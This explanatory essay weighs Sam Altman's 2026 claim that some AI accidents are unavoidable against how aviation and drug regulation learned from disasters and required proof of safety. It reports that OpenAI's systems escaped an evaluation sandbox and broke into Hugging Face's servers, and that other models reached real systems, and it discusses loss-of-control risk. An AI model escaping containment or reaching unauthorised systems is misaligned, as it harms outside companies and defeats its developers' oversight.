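# Accepting some unavoidable accidents from new technology: speed of release and safety in the AI industry

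## The claim that some AI accidents are unavoidable

Before a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) system, it has to decide how much it needs to know about the system's dangers. Older industries have settled this in two broad ways. Under a proof-before-release norm, a maker must show that its product is safe enough before anyone may sell it. Most countries treat new medicines this way. Under a learn-from-failure norm, people use a technology before anyone knows all its dangers, and investigators study each failure to improve the rules. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued that the AI industry should learn from its failures as aviation does.

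Sam Altman spoke with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, on 15 September at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference in San Francisco. "I do think that some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He named two American agencies as models, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. According to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’: Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate ‘framing’*, he wanted OpenAI and other companies to have a "great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents and to learn as much as they could from each one.

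In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Altman called this the worst accident OpenAI has seen, as Constantin reported in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (2026). He had compared AI with aviation, but he said he was not equating the breach with a plane crash, which he called "a much worse thing". According to Financial Express, he meant that learning quickly from small accidents might let the AI industry avoid accidents on that scale altogether. Many airline rules followed crashes that killed people. Altman's hope is therefore more ambitious than his comparison, since the AI industry would have to learn from small accidents what aviation often learned from large ones.

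Altman added the condition that companies should be ready to slow down or even stop if they reach a point where they cannot continue safely, according to Zhao Ying's Chinese report of the talk, *Altman: AI industry can handle safety risks*. In Veja's *‘O mundo está certo em ter medo’, diz Sam Altman* (2026), he says that alignment (the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend), safety and monitoring must always stay ahead of what the models can do. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed new regulation at the same conference but similarly advised running as fast as you can and pausing if the product is not going to be safe. The disagreement is over what evidence should make a developer stop and who judges that evidence, since hardly anyone disputes that it should stop at some point. Altman asked the public to trust the companies to do the right thing.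 Air passengers do not have to trust an airline in this way, because the NTSB's investigators do not work for it.

According to Constantin, Altman's most quoted line, that the world is "right to be afraid", referred to the possibility that a few AI companies might gain too much power over the economy and push a worldview on people. Several outlets took it as a comment on AI's dangers in general. The other big danger Altman named was a loss-of-control accident, after which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Tight restrictions on access may lower the risk of losing control but add to the first danger by leaving the technology in fewer hands.

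### Models, agents and accidents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by having a computer process enormous amounts of text and practice tasks, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. No programmer specifies the resulting behaviour, so even the developer has to find out what a new model can and will do through experiments, called evaluations. Some evaluations measure useful skills, while others measure dangerous ones, such as the ability to break into a computer. Developers usually run the dangerous ones in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no route to outside systems. Release means giving people outside the company access to the model. It can happen in stages, starting with a few customers and adding more as evidence of safety comes in.

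An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person has to act on it, whereas an agent can delete files or send payments itself. Agents can also do damage before release. During an evaluation, OpenAI's systems broke out of their sandbox and reached Hugging Face. A rule that dealt only with release dates would not have prevented this.

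TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026) records that Altman, speaking at Dreamforce, first called the Hugging Face breach an "accident" and later "obviously a terrifying incident". An accident is an unintended event in which a technology causes harm, whereas an incident is any event in which a system departs from what its makers meant or allowed, whether or not harm follows. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an accident but did not. If an agent finds a way out of its sandbox and an engineer closes it before the agent reaches anyone's computer, that is both an incident and a near miss. The Hugging Face breach was an incident because the systems went where nobody had authorised them to go, and it was also an accident because a real company suffered the intrusion.

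Near misses are important to Altman's argument because they can reveal the same faults as accidents without harming outsiders. An industry that reports near misses well therefore relies less on accidents to find those faults.

### "Some bad things": the Politico interview

On 4 October Politico published an interview with Altman in the first edition of Decoded, its new daily newsletter and podcast. Interviewer Brendan Bordelon asked how OpenAI differs from its rival Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for slower development. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane': Sam Altman Sparks Horror* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI believes "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He added that his preference for "lighter touch" regulation means accepting that some bad things will happen while society works out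 how to be resilient.

Sam Altman would refuse a world with no major hacks, misuse or scams if it meant restricting the technology, according to Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good than harm with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* prints a slightly different wording of his answer, in which the benefits include "people having the agency", meaning their own say in how they use AI. The alternative he had in mind was a single laboratory in San Francisco that keeps the technology to itself and hands out the benefits, which he called "completely unacceptable". His October argument is mainly about who gets access and under what rules, so a developer could agree with all of it and still test a model for another year before giving anyone access.

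Altman does not, however, accept the most extreme risks, among them a serious loss of control over AI systems. Globes' *Sam Altman: "We have to accept that bad things will happen because of AI"*, a Hebrew report of the interview, likewise distinguishes the scams, misuse and hacks he accepts from the truly catastrophic scenarios he does not. Tom's Guide wrote that he "doesn't buy into" catastrophic risks, which suggests he thinks they are unreal, but that is hard to reconcile with his other statements. At Dreamforce he had named a loss-of-control accident as one of the two big dangers. When Fortune asked him in September about a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said he had no idea how anyone could arrive at such an estimate, but that companies must not take a risk of that size, or even one of eight or six per cent.

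Most of the reactions that Common Dreams collected were furious. The commentator Wajahat Ali and Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, wanted a political movement against the industry, and Joshua Topolsky, a co-founder of The Verge, wrote that no one should accept Altman's position. None of the three gave much of an argument, but Adam Carlson, the founder of Zenith Polls, objected that Altman talked about accepting bad things "without specifying exactly what you mean". Altman had named hacks, misuse and scams, but he didn't say how much harm they might do, and most people would want to know that before they agreed.

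Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, complained that the companies ask the public to accept harm for the companies' own "massive profits", and that they do not know the limits of what they are unleashing. The first complaint is really about consent, because people who lose their savings to an AI-assisted scam mostly do not own shares in OpenAI and had no part in the decision. The second is more awkward for Altman, because his position depends on separating ordinary harm from catastrophe. Tom's Guide cites the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which gives financial losses of more than $100 billion as one example of a catastrophic outcome. A large enough hack could pass that mark, and would then be among both the harms that Altman accepts and those that he rules out.

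*Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI has recently backed tougher rules, so the interview does not give the company's full position on regulation. But Aronoff has a point about character, since Altman's sincerity has no bearing on whether his argument is sound.

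### From unavoidable accidents to earlier release

People who argue about these remarks easily confuse three claims. The first is a prediction that no developer can eliminate accidents. The second is a value judgement that some accidents are worth accepting for the benefits. The third is advice that developers should therefore release their systems sooner.

Altman made the prediction at Dreamforce and the value judgement in the Politico interview. He did not give the advice on either occasion, and his readiness to slow down or stop conflicts with it. The advice does closely resemble OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems to the public partly to learn from their use. In a speech that dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises, he defended the practice, arguing that AI development will be unpredictable, and said it had so far let society absorb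 new capabilities.

Even the prediction that some accidents are unavoidable is open to argument. Scholars of nuclear power have disputed for decades whether good organisation can prevent serious accidents in very complex systems, or whether they will happen whatever anyone does. Calling accidents with a technology unavoidable also assumes that people will go on to build and use it.

Even if the prediction and the value judgement are both true, the advice does not follow. Medicine regulators accept both claims about drugs. They know that no clinical trial will find every side effect, and they approve drugs that they expect to harm some patients, but they still require trials first.

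In an invented example, a system would cause ten accidents if its maker released it today and four if the maker tested it for six more months. No amount of testing would bring the number below two. Some accidents with this system are therefore unavoidable and may be well worth accepting, but waiting six months would prevent six others. Releasing today is better only if the benefits people would lose in those six months outweigh the harm of those six accidents. The two unavoidable accidents don't affect the comparison, because they happen either way.

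The claim that some accidents are unavoidable justifies earlier release only if one adds further premises. The most obvious is that more testing would not find the remaining faults. This premise has some merit, since users try things that no tester thinks of. But it is a much stronger claim than that tests miss some faults, and it is false in the example above. Self-driving cars provide the clearest test of the premise, because their makers count both miles and crashes, and one can calculate how much a given number of miles proves.

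The case for accepting some accidents also requires that delay be harmful. Altman's estimate of orders of magnitude more good than harm does not show this, because it compares a world with widely available AI to one without it. Postponing a release loses only the benefits from the months of delay. Those benefits can still be large. If an AI system helps cure a disease, a later release cannot save the patients who die during the extra testing. Medicine is a useful comparison because drug regulators have had to weigh such deaths against the harm of approving a bad drug.

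A norm of learning from failure is useful only if people can learn from accidents. Someone must be able to trace the cause, have a reason to look for it, and tell others in the field. Aviation built institutions to do this. Chatbot makers relied more on wide public use to find out what went wrong, and their record is the best evidence on whether developers learn things from early release that testers could not have found on their own.

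Developers then have to apply the lesson to the next system before that system fails, and the speed of AI development weakens the comparison with aircraft. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a repair after one crash protects many later flights. AI developers replace their models within months, and the successor may fail in different ways. Altman told Axios (2026) on 3 September, less than two months after the Hugging Face breach, that "it has all gone quite well so far". In the same interview he granted that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable, though developers also have better tools to meet it. It is unclear whether the tools will improve as fast as the challenge grows, and a good record with weaker models is only modest evidence about stronger ones. This premise is weakest for the AI agents of 2026. Globes notes that within a few months models from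 both OpenAI and Anthropic left closed test environments and reached real systems. It also ran a headline about a senior figure who had left OpenAI with the warning that the time for trial and error was over.

All of this assumes that people can recover from the harm. A company can rebuild its servers after a hack, and a bank can sometimes refund the victim of a scam, so the industry can still apply what it learned. After a serious loss of control, people might not have that chance. Altman concedes this in the limit he sets, which narrows his argument considerably. The chance to learn from accidents can justify using a system only if it could not cause an accident of that kind, and somebody has to establish this before the system is in use. Whether anyone can do so is a question for the theory of how much caution irreversible harm requires.

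Altman has since moved further in this direction. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he wrote on 30 November 2026 that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (superintelligence here means AI well beyond human ability). He wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and people's own capabilities grow. This comes close to a proof-before-release norm for the most capable systems, since developers would have to show progress on safety before raising the limit.

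## Commercial aviation: how crashes and near misses became rules

Airlines, manufacturers and governments have spent more than seventy years turning accidents into rules, which is why Altman could offer aviation as a model for AI. One of the best-known cases is the British de Havilland Comet, which in May 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry passengers.

### The Comet

The Comet flew higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The fuselage stretched slightly on each flight and relaxed on landing. Repeated loads of this kind can cause small cracks that grow until the metal breaks, a process called metal fatigue. In the early 1950s, engineers had little experience of it in pressurised cabins.

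According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing all 43 people aboard, and an Indian inquiry blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. Comet flights stopped while de Havilland altered the aircraft to guard against every cause its engineers could imagine, including engine fires and wing fatigue, but nobody yet suspected fatigue in the cabin. The Comets returned to service on 23 March, while salvage crews were still bringing up wreckage. Sixteen days later a third broke up near Naples, killing 21. The authorities then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, without which it could not carry passengers.

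The Naples wreck lay too deep for salvage crews to recover much of it, so the investigation depended on the pieces off Elba. The crews used underwater television cameras for the first time and had raised 70 per cent of that aircraft by the end of August. Engineers also sank a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of successive flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the fuselage apart as it would with air. This aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, the fuselage tore open at the corner of a squarish window in an escape hatch.

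The engineers then used a scale model to work out where the matching pieces of the Elba aircraft would have fallen. Within hours of moving the search there, the crews found a section of the cabin roof with two more squarish windows and clear marks of metal fatigue. The first crack had started in this section. Sharp corners concentrate stress, and the stress at the Comet's window corners was far higher than de Havilland had calculated.

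De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice normal pressure, though British rules required only 1.33 times. When regulators began to ask for more fatigue testing in the summer of 1953, a year after the Comet entered service, the company put its test fuselage through 16,000 simulated flights before it failed. It planned to use each aircraft for only 10,000. But it had used the same fuselage for both tests, and the pressure test had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not been through that test. The Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft after 900.

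The Comet therefore gives mixed support to the view that only use can reveal a new technology's faults. The crashes taught engineers something new, and according to the official report on the Elba crash, they still had much to learn about fatigue. But the tank test found the fault on the ground, with nobody aboard. De Havilland could have run the same test on an untouched fuselage before selling any Comets, if anyone had understood why that mattered.

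In July 1956 Britain changed its rules so that makers had to test a complete cabin for fatigue, using one that had not been through earlier strength tests. De Havilland switched to oval windows. Boeing and other manufacturers took a different approach called fail-safe design, in which other parts can carry the load if one part cracks. Regulators later combined the two approaches in a standard called damage tolerance, which requires an aircraft with a crack to stay safe until an inspection can be expected to find it. After the Comet, manufacturers thus had to prove before release that their aircraft were protected against fatigue failure. Fatigue accidents still happened, however. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage in flight, partly because of fatigue damage that inspectors had missed.

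### From an investigation to a binding rule

Most countries now investigate crashes under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The annex makes preventing future accidents the only purpose of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads, and the countries that built, registered and operated the aircraft may take part. Courts can still decide separately who should pay or go to prison. The two processes are kept apart because a mechanic who expects her statement to convict her will probably say as little as possible.

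In the United States, the NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes her agency as independent and charged by Congress with establishing the facts and probable cause of every such accident. Its independence from the FAA is important because the FAA writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control, so the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to a crash. American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

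Investigators start with the wreckage, the flight recorders, maintenance records and interviews. The airline and the manufacturer contribute experts because they know the aircraft best, but only the members of the National Transportation Safety Board vote on the probable cause and on recommendations. The board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the FAA has to reply to those addressed to it, and the board publicly grades its response.

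When the FAA decides that a type of aircraft has an unsafe defect, it issues an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect, repair or fly the aircraft in a specified way. It can do this within days. A new requirement for future aircraft or for the whole industry usually takes far longer, because the FAA has to publish a proposal, estimate its costs and answer public comments. An investigation board for AI, which some people have proposed, would therefore also need a regulator that can act on its findings.

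### TWA 514 and the reporting of near misses

All of these procedures start after a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in bad weather. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, although there was higher ground ahead. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

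About six weeks before the TWA crash, which killed 92 people, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's. The regulator did not pass the warning on either, so the TWA crew never heard about the near miss.

In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for reporting near misses and promised not to punish those who used it. Pilots had little reason to trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts may call the person who filed a report for details. They then remove names and other identifying information and add the report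 to a public database. They also send out alerts about urgent hazards.

If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she broke the rule deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident, or if the FAA has found her in violation in the previous five years. This safe harbour (a promise not to punish people who promptly report their failures) therefore covers near misses but not crashes. It matters to pilots because the FAA can otherwise punish them. AI engineers hold no licences that anyone could suspend, so a similar promise would protect them much less.

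Airlines later added their own confidential programmes and began to share data from flight recorders. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, traced this cooperation to the run of accidents in the 1990s, when crashes were starting to seem almost normal. He said companies needed protection from enforcement before they would share what they knew, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026).

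### How much safer flying has become

In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By this measure, flying became about 39 times safer. The United States went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal airliner crash.

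Figures for all civil flying show a slower improvement, partly because they include small private aircraft, which crash much more often than airliners. In *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, Daleo cites NTSB figures showing that the rate fell from about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to about 4.5 in 2024, and deaths fell from 477 to 321. Daleo was reporting a dispute between the NTSB and the writer James Fallows, who had argued that the foundations of American air safety might be cracking. The available counts do not show safety declining so far. For example, the rate at which aircraft, vehicles or people wrongly enter runways was lower in 2026 than in any of the previous six years.

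It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from studying accidents, because jet engines, weather radar, flight simulators and better navigation arrived in the same decades. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan looked for the effect in the records of American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes tended to have fewer accidents later. They argue that a mixture of causes makes an airline search more deeply, while a run of similar events makes it easy to blame the pilot.

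This benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines, which had narrower operations. Airlines with broader operations learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. The study is observational, so other differences between the airlines could explain the result. Still, it suggests that accidents alone do not make a company safer, and that a lot depends on how thoroughly the company looks for the causes.

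### Proof before the first passenger

People who compare AI with aviation tend to talk about crash investigations and leave out certification. A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner for passenger service until a regulator has certified its design, which takes years of calculations, ground tests and test flights. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate, the airline needs permission to operate, and the pilots must qualify on that type of aircraft.

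The strictest requirement covers failures that would probably destroy the aircraft. American and European regulators call these catastrophic and require the manufacturer to show that each is "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure have a catastrophic result, however unlikely that failure is.

The number comes from a short calculation. When regulators worked it out, airliners had about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, so each could use up only a hundredth of the allowance:

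1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no manufacturer can demonstrate such a low failure rate with test flights. Manufacturers instead test the parts separately and calculate how likely they are to fail together. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps and needs only one to keep flying. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is wrong if the failures are not independent, for example if one leak can disable both pumps. Regulators do not accept such calculations for mistakes in software, and instead require stricter methods of writing and checking the code when a mistake could do more harm.

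An AI developer could not copy this method today. It would need a list of the ways its model might fail and parts with known failure rates, and a model trained on vast amounts of text provides neither. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can prove a frontier model safe to aviation's standard. Aviation does rely on such proof, however, and crash investigators look for the few faults that certification missed.

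A defender of early release could reply that airlines carried passengers for decades before anyone could have written such a standard, and that AI is still in its early years. This argument has some merit, since the calculation starts from an accident rate that regulators learned from actual crashes. But an early airliner carried a few dozen people who had chosen to board it, while a developer can give a new AI model to millions of users within days. Requirements for proof are also older than the jet age. A British rule of 1948 required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote", and the FAA's history of the Comet suggests that the aircraft did not meet this requirement.

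### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing did not classify an unwanted activation as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The one-in-a-billion standard therefore did not apply to the failure that later brought down two aircraft. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf also did much of the certification work.

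In late October 2018, a nearly new 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*. The learning process moved quickly at first. On 7 November, the FAA issued a directive that told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping. On 3 December, FlightGlobal reports, the agency completed a formal estimate of the remaining risk, which found that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it.

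The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. About four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the type that month, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

The FAA had an argument for not grounding the aircraft despite the estimate of 15 crashes. PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* explains that the estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were flying before the second crash. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one for every 320 aircraft over their whole working lives. If each aircraft flies for 30 years (an assumption for illustration only), the chance of at least one crash among 400 of them within 133 days is about 1.5 per cent. The FAA could therefore have believed that Boeing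 would have time to correct the software while pilots followed the directive.

A 1.5 per cent chance is very high when the event would kill more than a hundred people and the passengers know nothing about the risk. The estimate was also probably far too low. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, despite the many simultaneous alarms. The Lion Air crash had also come after less than two years of service with a small fleet, which was some reason to doubt that such crashes would be so rare.

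The FAA told Roll Call that it had used the analysis to validate its directive to pilots (*FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). FAA administrator Stephen Dickson would not call the decision to keep the plane flying a mistake, though he accepted that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve". Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the crashes, said that the agency had "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives.

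When the Comets returned to service in March 1954, nobody knew why the Elba aircraft had broken up. The FAA did not have that excuse in December 2018, because it knew which system was responsible and had estimated the risk. Waiting for a repair would have caused passengers little trouble, since airlines could have carried most of them on other aircraft. Boeing and its customers would have borne most of the cost. A company facing this choice alone has a strong reason to hope that a warning to users will be enough.

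### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

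The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River that the FAA had drawn beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet along the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. Controllers relied mainly on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and stay clear. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, up to 12 aircraft at a time. The helicopter's crew reported that they had the jet in sight. The controller told them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and the crew missed the instruction. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

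There had been many warnings. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial operations in that period. Homendy gives the monthly average as 390 and explains that the count includes any pair that came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which is not necessarily dangerous if the pilots can see each other. In 85 of the encounters, however, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

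After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed that the FAA move or close that part of Route 4. The group made more proposals in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never told them why the FAA had not acted on them. The group also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous spots on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because its charting standards used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

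People used the confidential reporting that followed TWA 514. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport in one of the available systems alone. Controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable using theirs, but some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems and would speak only once they had retired or were about to.

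The failure was in how people handled the reports. An FAA computer system flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them looked mainly for broken rules and classified none as a near midair collision. Often nobody told helicopter operators that their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision alarm. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The Army did not routinely collect flight data that would have shown its helicopters exceeding the height limit.

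In testimony, Homendy explained part of this with the normalisation of deviance, an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People depart slightly from a safe practice to get the work done, nothing bad happens, and the change gradually comes to seem normal. Controllers at Reagan National spoke of having to "make it work". Some helicopter crews had got into the habit of reporting an airliner in sight before they had found it. Every safe landing made the arrangement look safer than it was, and an AI company can make the same mistake if it takes a run of harmless incidents as proof that its safeguards are adequate.

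On 11 March 2025 the NTSB called the arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and asked the FAA to keep helicopters off that part of the route when airliners were using the runway. Three days later the FAA removed the section from its charts altogether. The crash had led within 44 days to a change that controllers had been requesting since 2013. This counts against Altman's hope that the AI industry can learn enough from small accidents to avoid large ones, because aviation has far better institutions for learning from them and still failed to prevent this crash.

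The investigation at least showed the value of an independent board, because an agency that investigated itself would have found it much easier to blame the helicopter crew alone. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decisions. The FAA had put the route too close to the runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed it and had not acted on recommendations. The board also found fault with the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army. According to Homendy, the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information that investigators had requested.

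Implementation has been slower. The board issued 50 recommendations in January 2026. Six months later Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps. By then the FAA had cut the hourly limit on arrivals from 36 to 26 before raising it to 30, and in May 2026 it said controllers near congested airports were now using radar to separate helicopters from airliners instead of relying on pilots' eyesight, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

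In November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a review that Congress had requested. The review found that some of the hazards remained almost two years after the collision, according to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*. The committee criticised the FAA for correcting breaches of procedure without asking what caused them, and for not consistently checking whether its corrections reduced the risk. It wanted Congress to require a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing additional flights. The same month, Homendy said the Army could resume helicopter training near the airport as early as 1 December, according to CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights*. The FAA said it had not received a formal request and would have to approve the flights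 first.

One of the NTSB's most important recommendations concerns equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns pilots of nearby traffic. In the board's simulation, such a system would have alerted the jet's crew to the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision. The alarm they had gave them about 20 seconds and did not announce where to look. The board had recommended this technology after earlier collisions, but in November 2024, about two months before this one, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements for the time being. By late November 2026, leaders in Congress had agreed in principle to make traffic alerts mandatory, but Congress still had to pass the law.

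## Medicines: proof of safety before sale, and what the delay costs

Drug regulators, like aviation regulators, demand proof of safety before release and keep learning from harm that occurs afterward. But drug regulators rely more on proof and let companies spend years collecting it, so medicine is a good field for studying the harm caused by delay. In the United States, both laws that established the norm of requiring proof before a drug's release followed disasters.

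### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. Sulfanilamide, one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infections, was sold as tablets or powder. The S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid that children would swallow, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the taste, smell and appearance of its "elixir" but did not test whether it was poisonous. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 adults and 34 children died that autumn after taking it for illnesses ranging from sore throats to gonorrhoea.

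The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. The remaining few gallons caused all the deaths. The FDA could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal grounds to act.

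Before the deaths, medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a test on a few animals would have revealed the danger, although Massengill's owner said that nobody could have foreseen it. Scientists therefore learned little from this accident that they could not easily have learned beforehand, and its main effect was political. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that Congress had settled most of its arguments about a new drug law by 1937 but had stopped making progress. According to the FDA's history, the bill had been stalled for five years before the public outcry pushed it through. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938.

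The 1938 law required a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* explains that the FDA had mainly confiscated adulterated drugs before the law, and increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones after it.

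### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, marketed as an unusually safe sedative. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused malformations, such as missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died in infancy. The maker withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the malformations.

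In September 1960 another company, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, found the evidence of safety poor and kept asking for more. She was still holding up the application when the news came from Germany. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States, compared with several thousand in West Germany, where companies did not have to prove to the government that a drug was safe before selling it.

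This is a very clear comparison of the two norms, but it makes testing look somewhat more effective than it was. None of Richardson-Merrell's tests had revealed the malformations, and Kelsey, whose first concern was nerve damage in adults, did not predict them. The delay protected American families partly because the drug was already in use elsewhere, and the harm to children there revealed the danger. If every country had waited, somebody would still have had to think of testing the drug on pregnant animals and to choose a suitable species, since rats are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits.

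Congress was already considering a drug bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959 on new drugs that cost too much and did too little. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that the bill would have passed without thalidomide. The 1962 law required makers to prove that a drug was effective for the uses they claimed, as well as safe. It removed the 180-day limit, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not answered in time. It also required companies to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop them.

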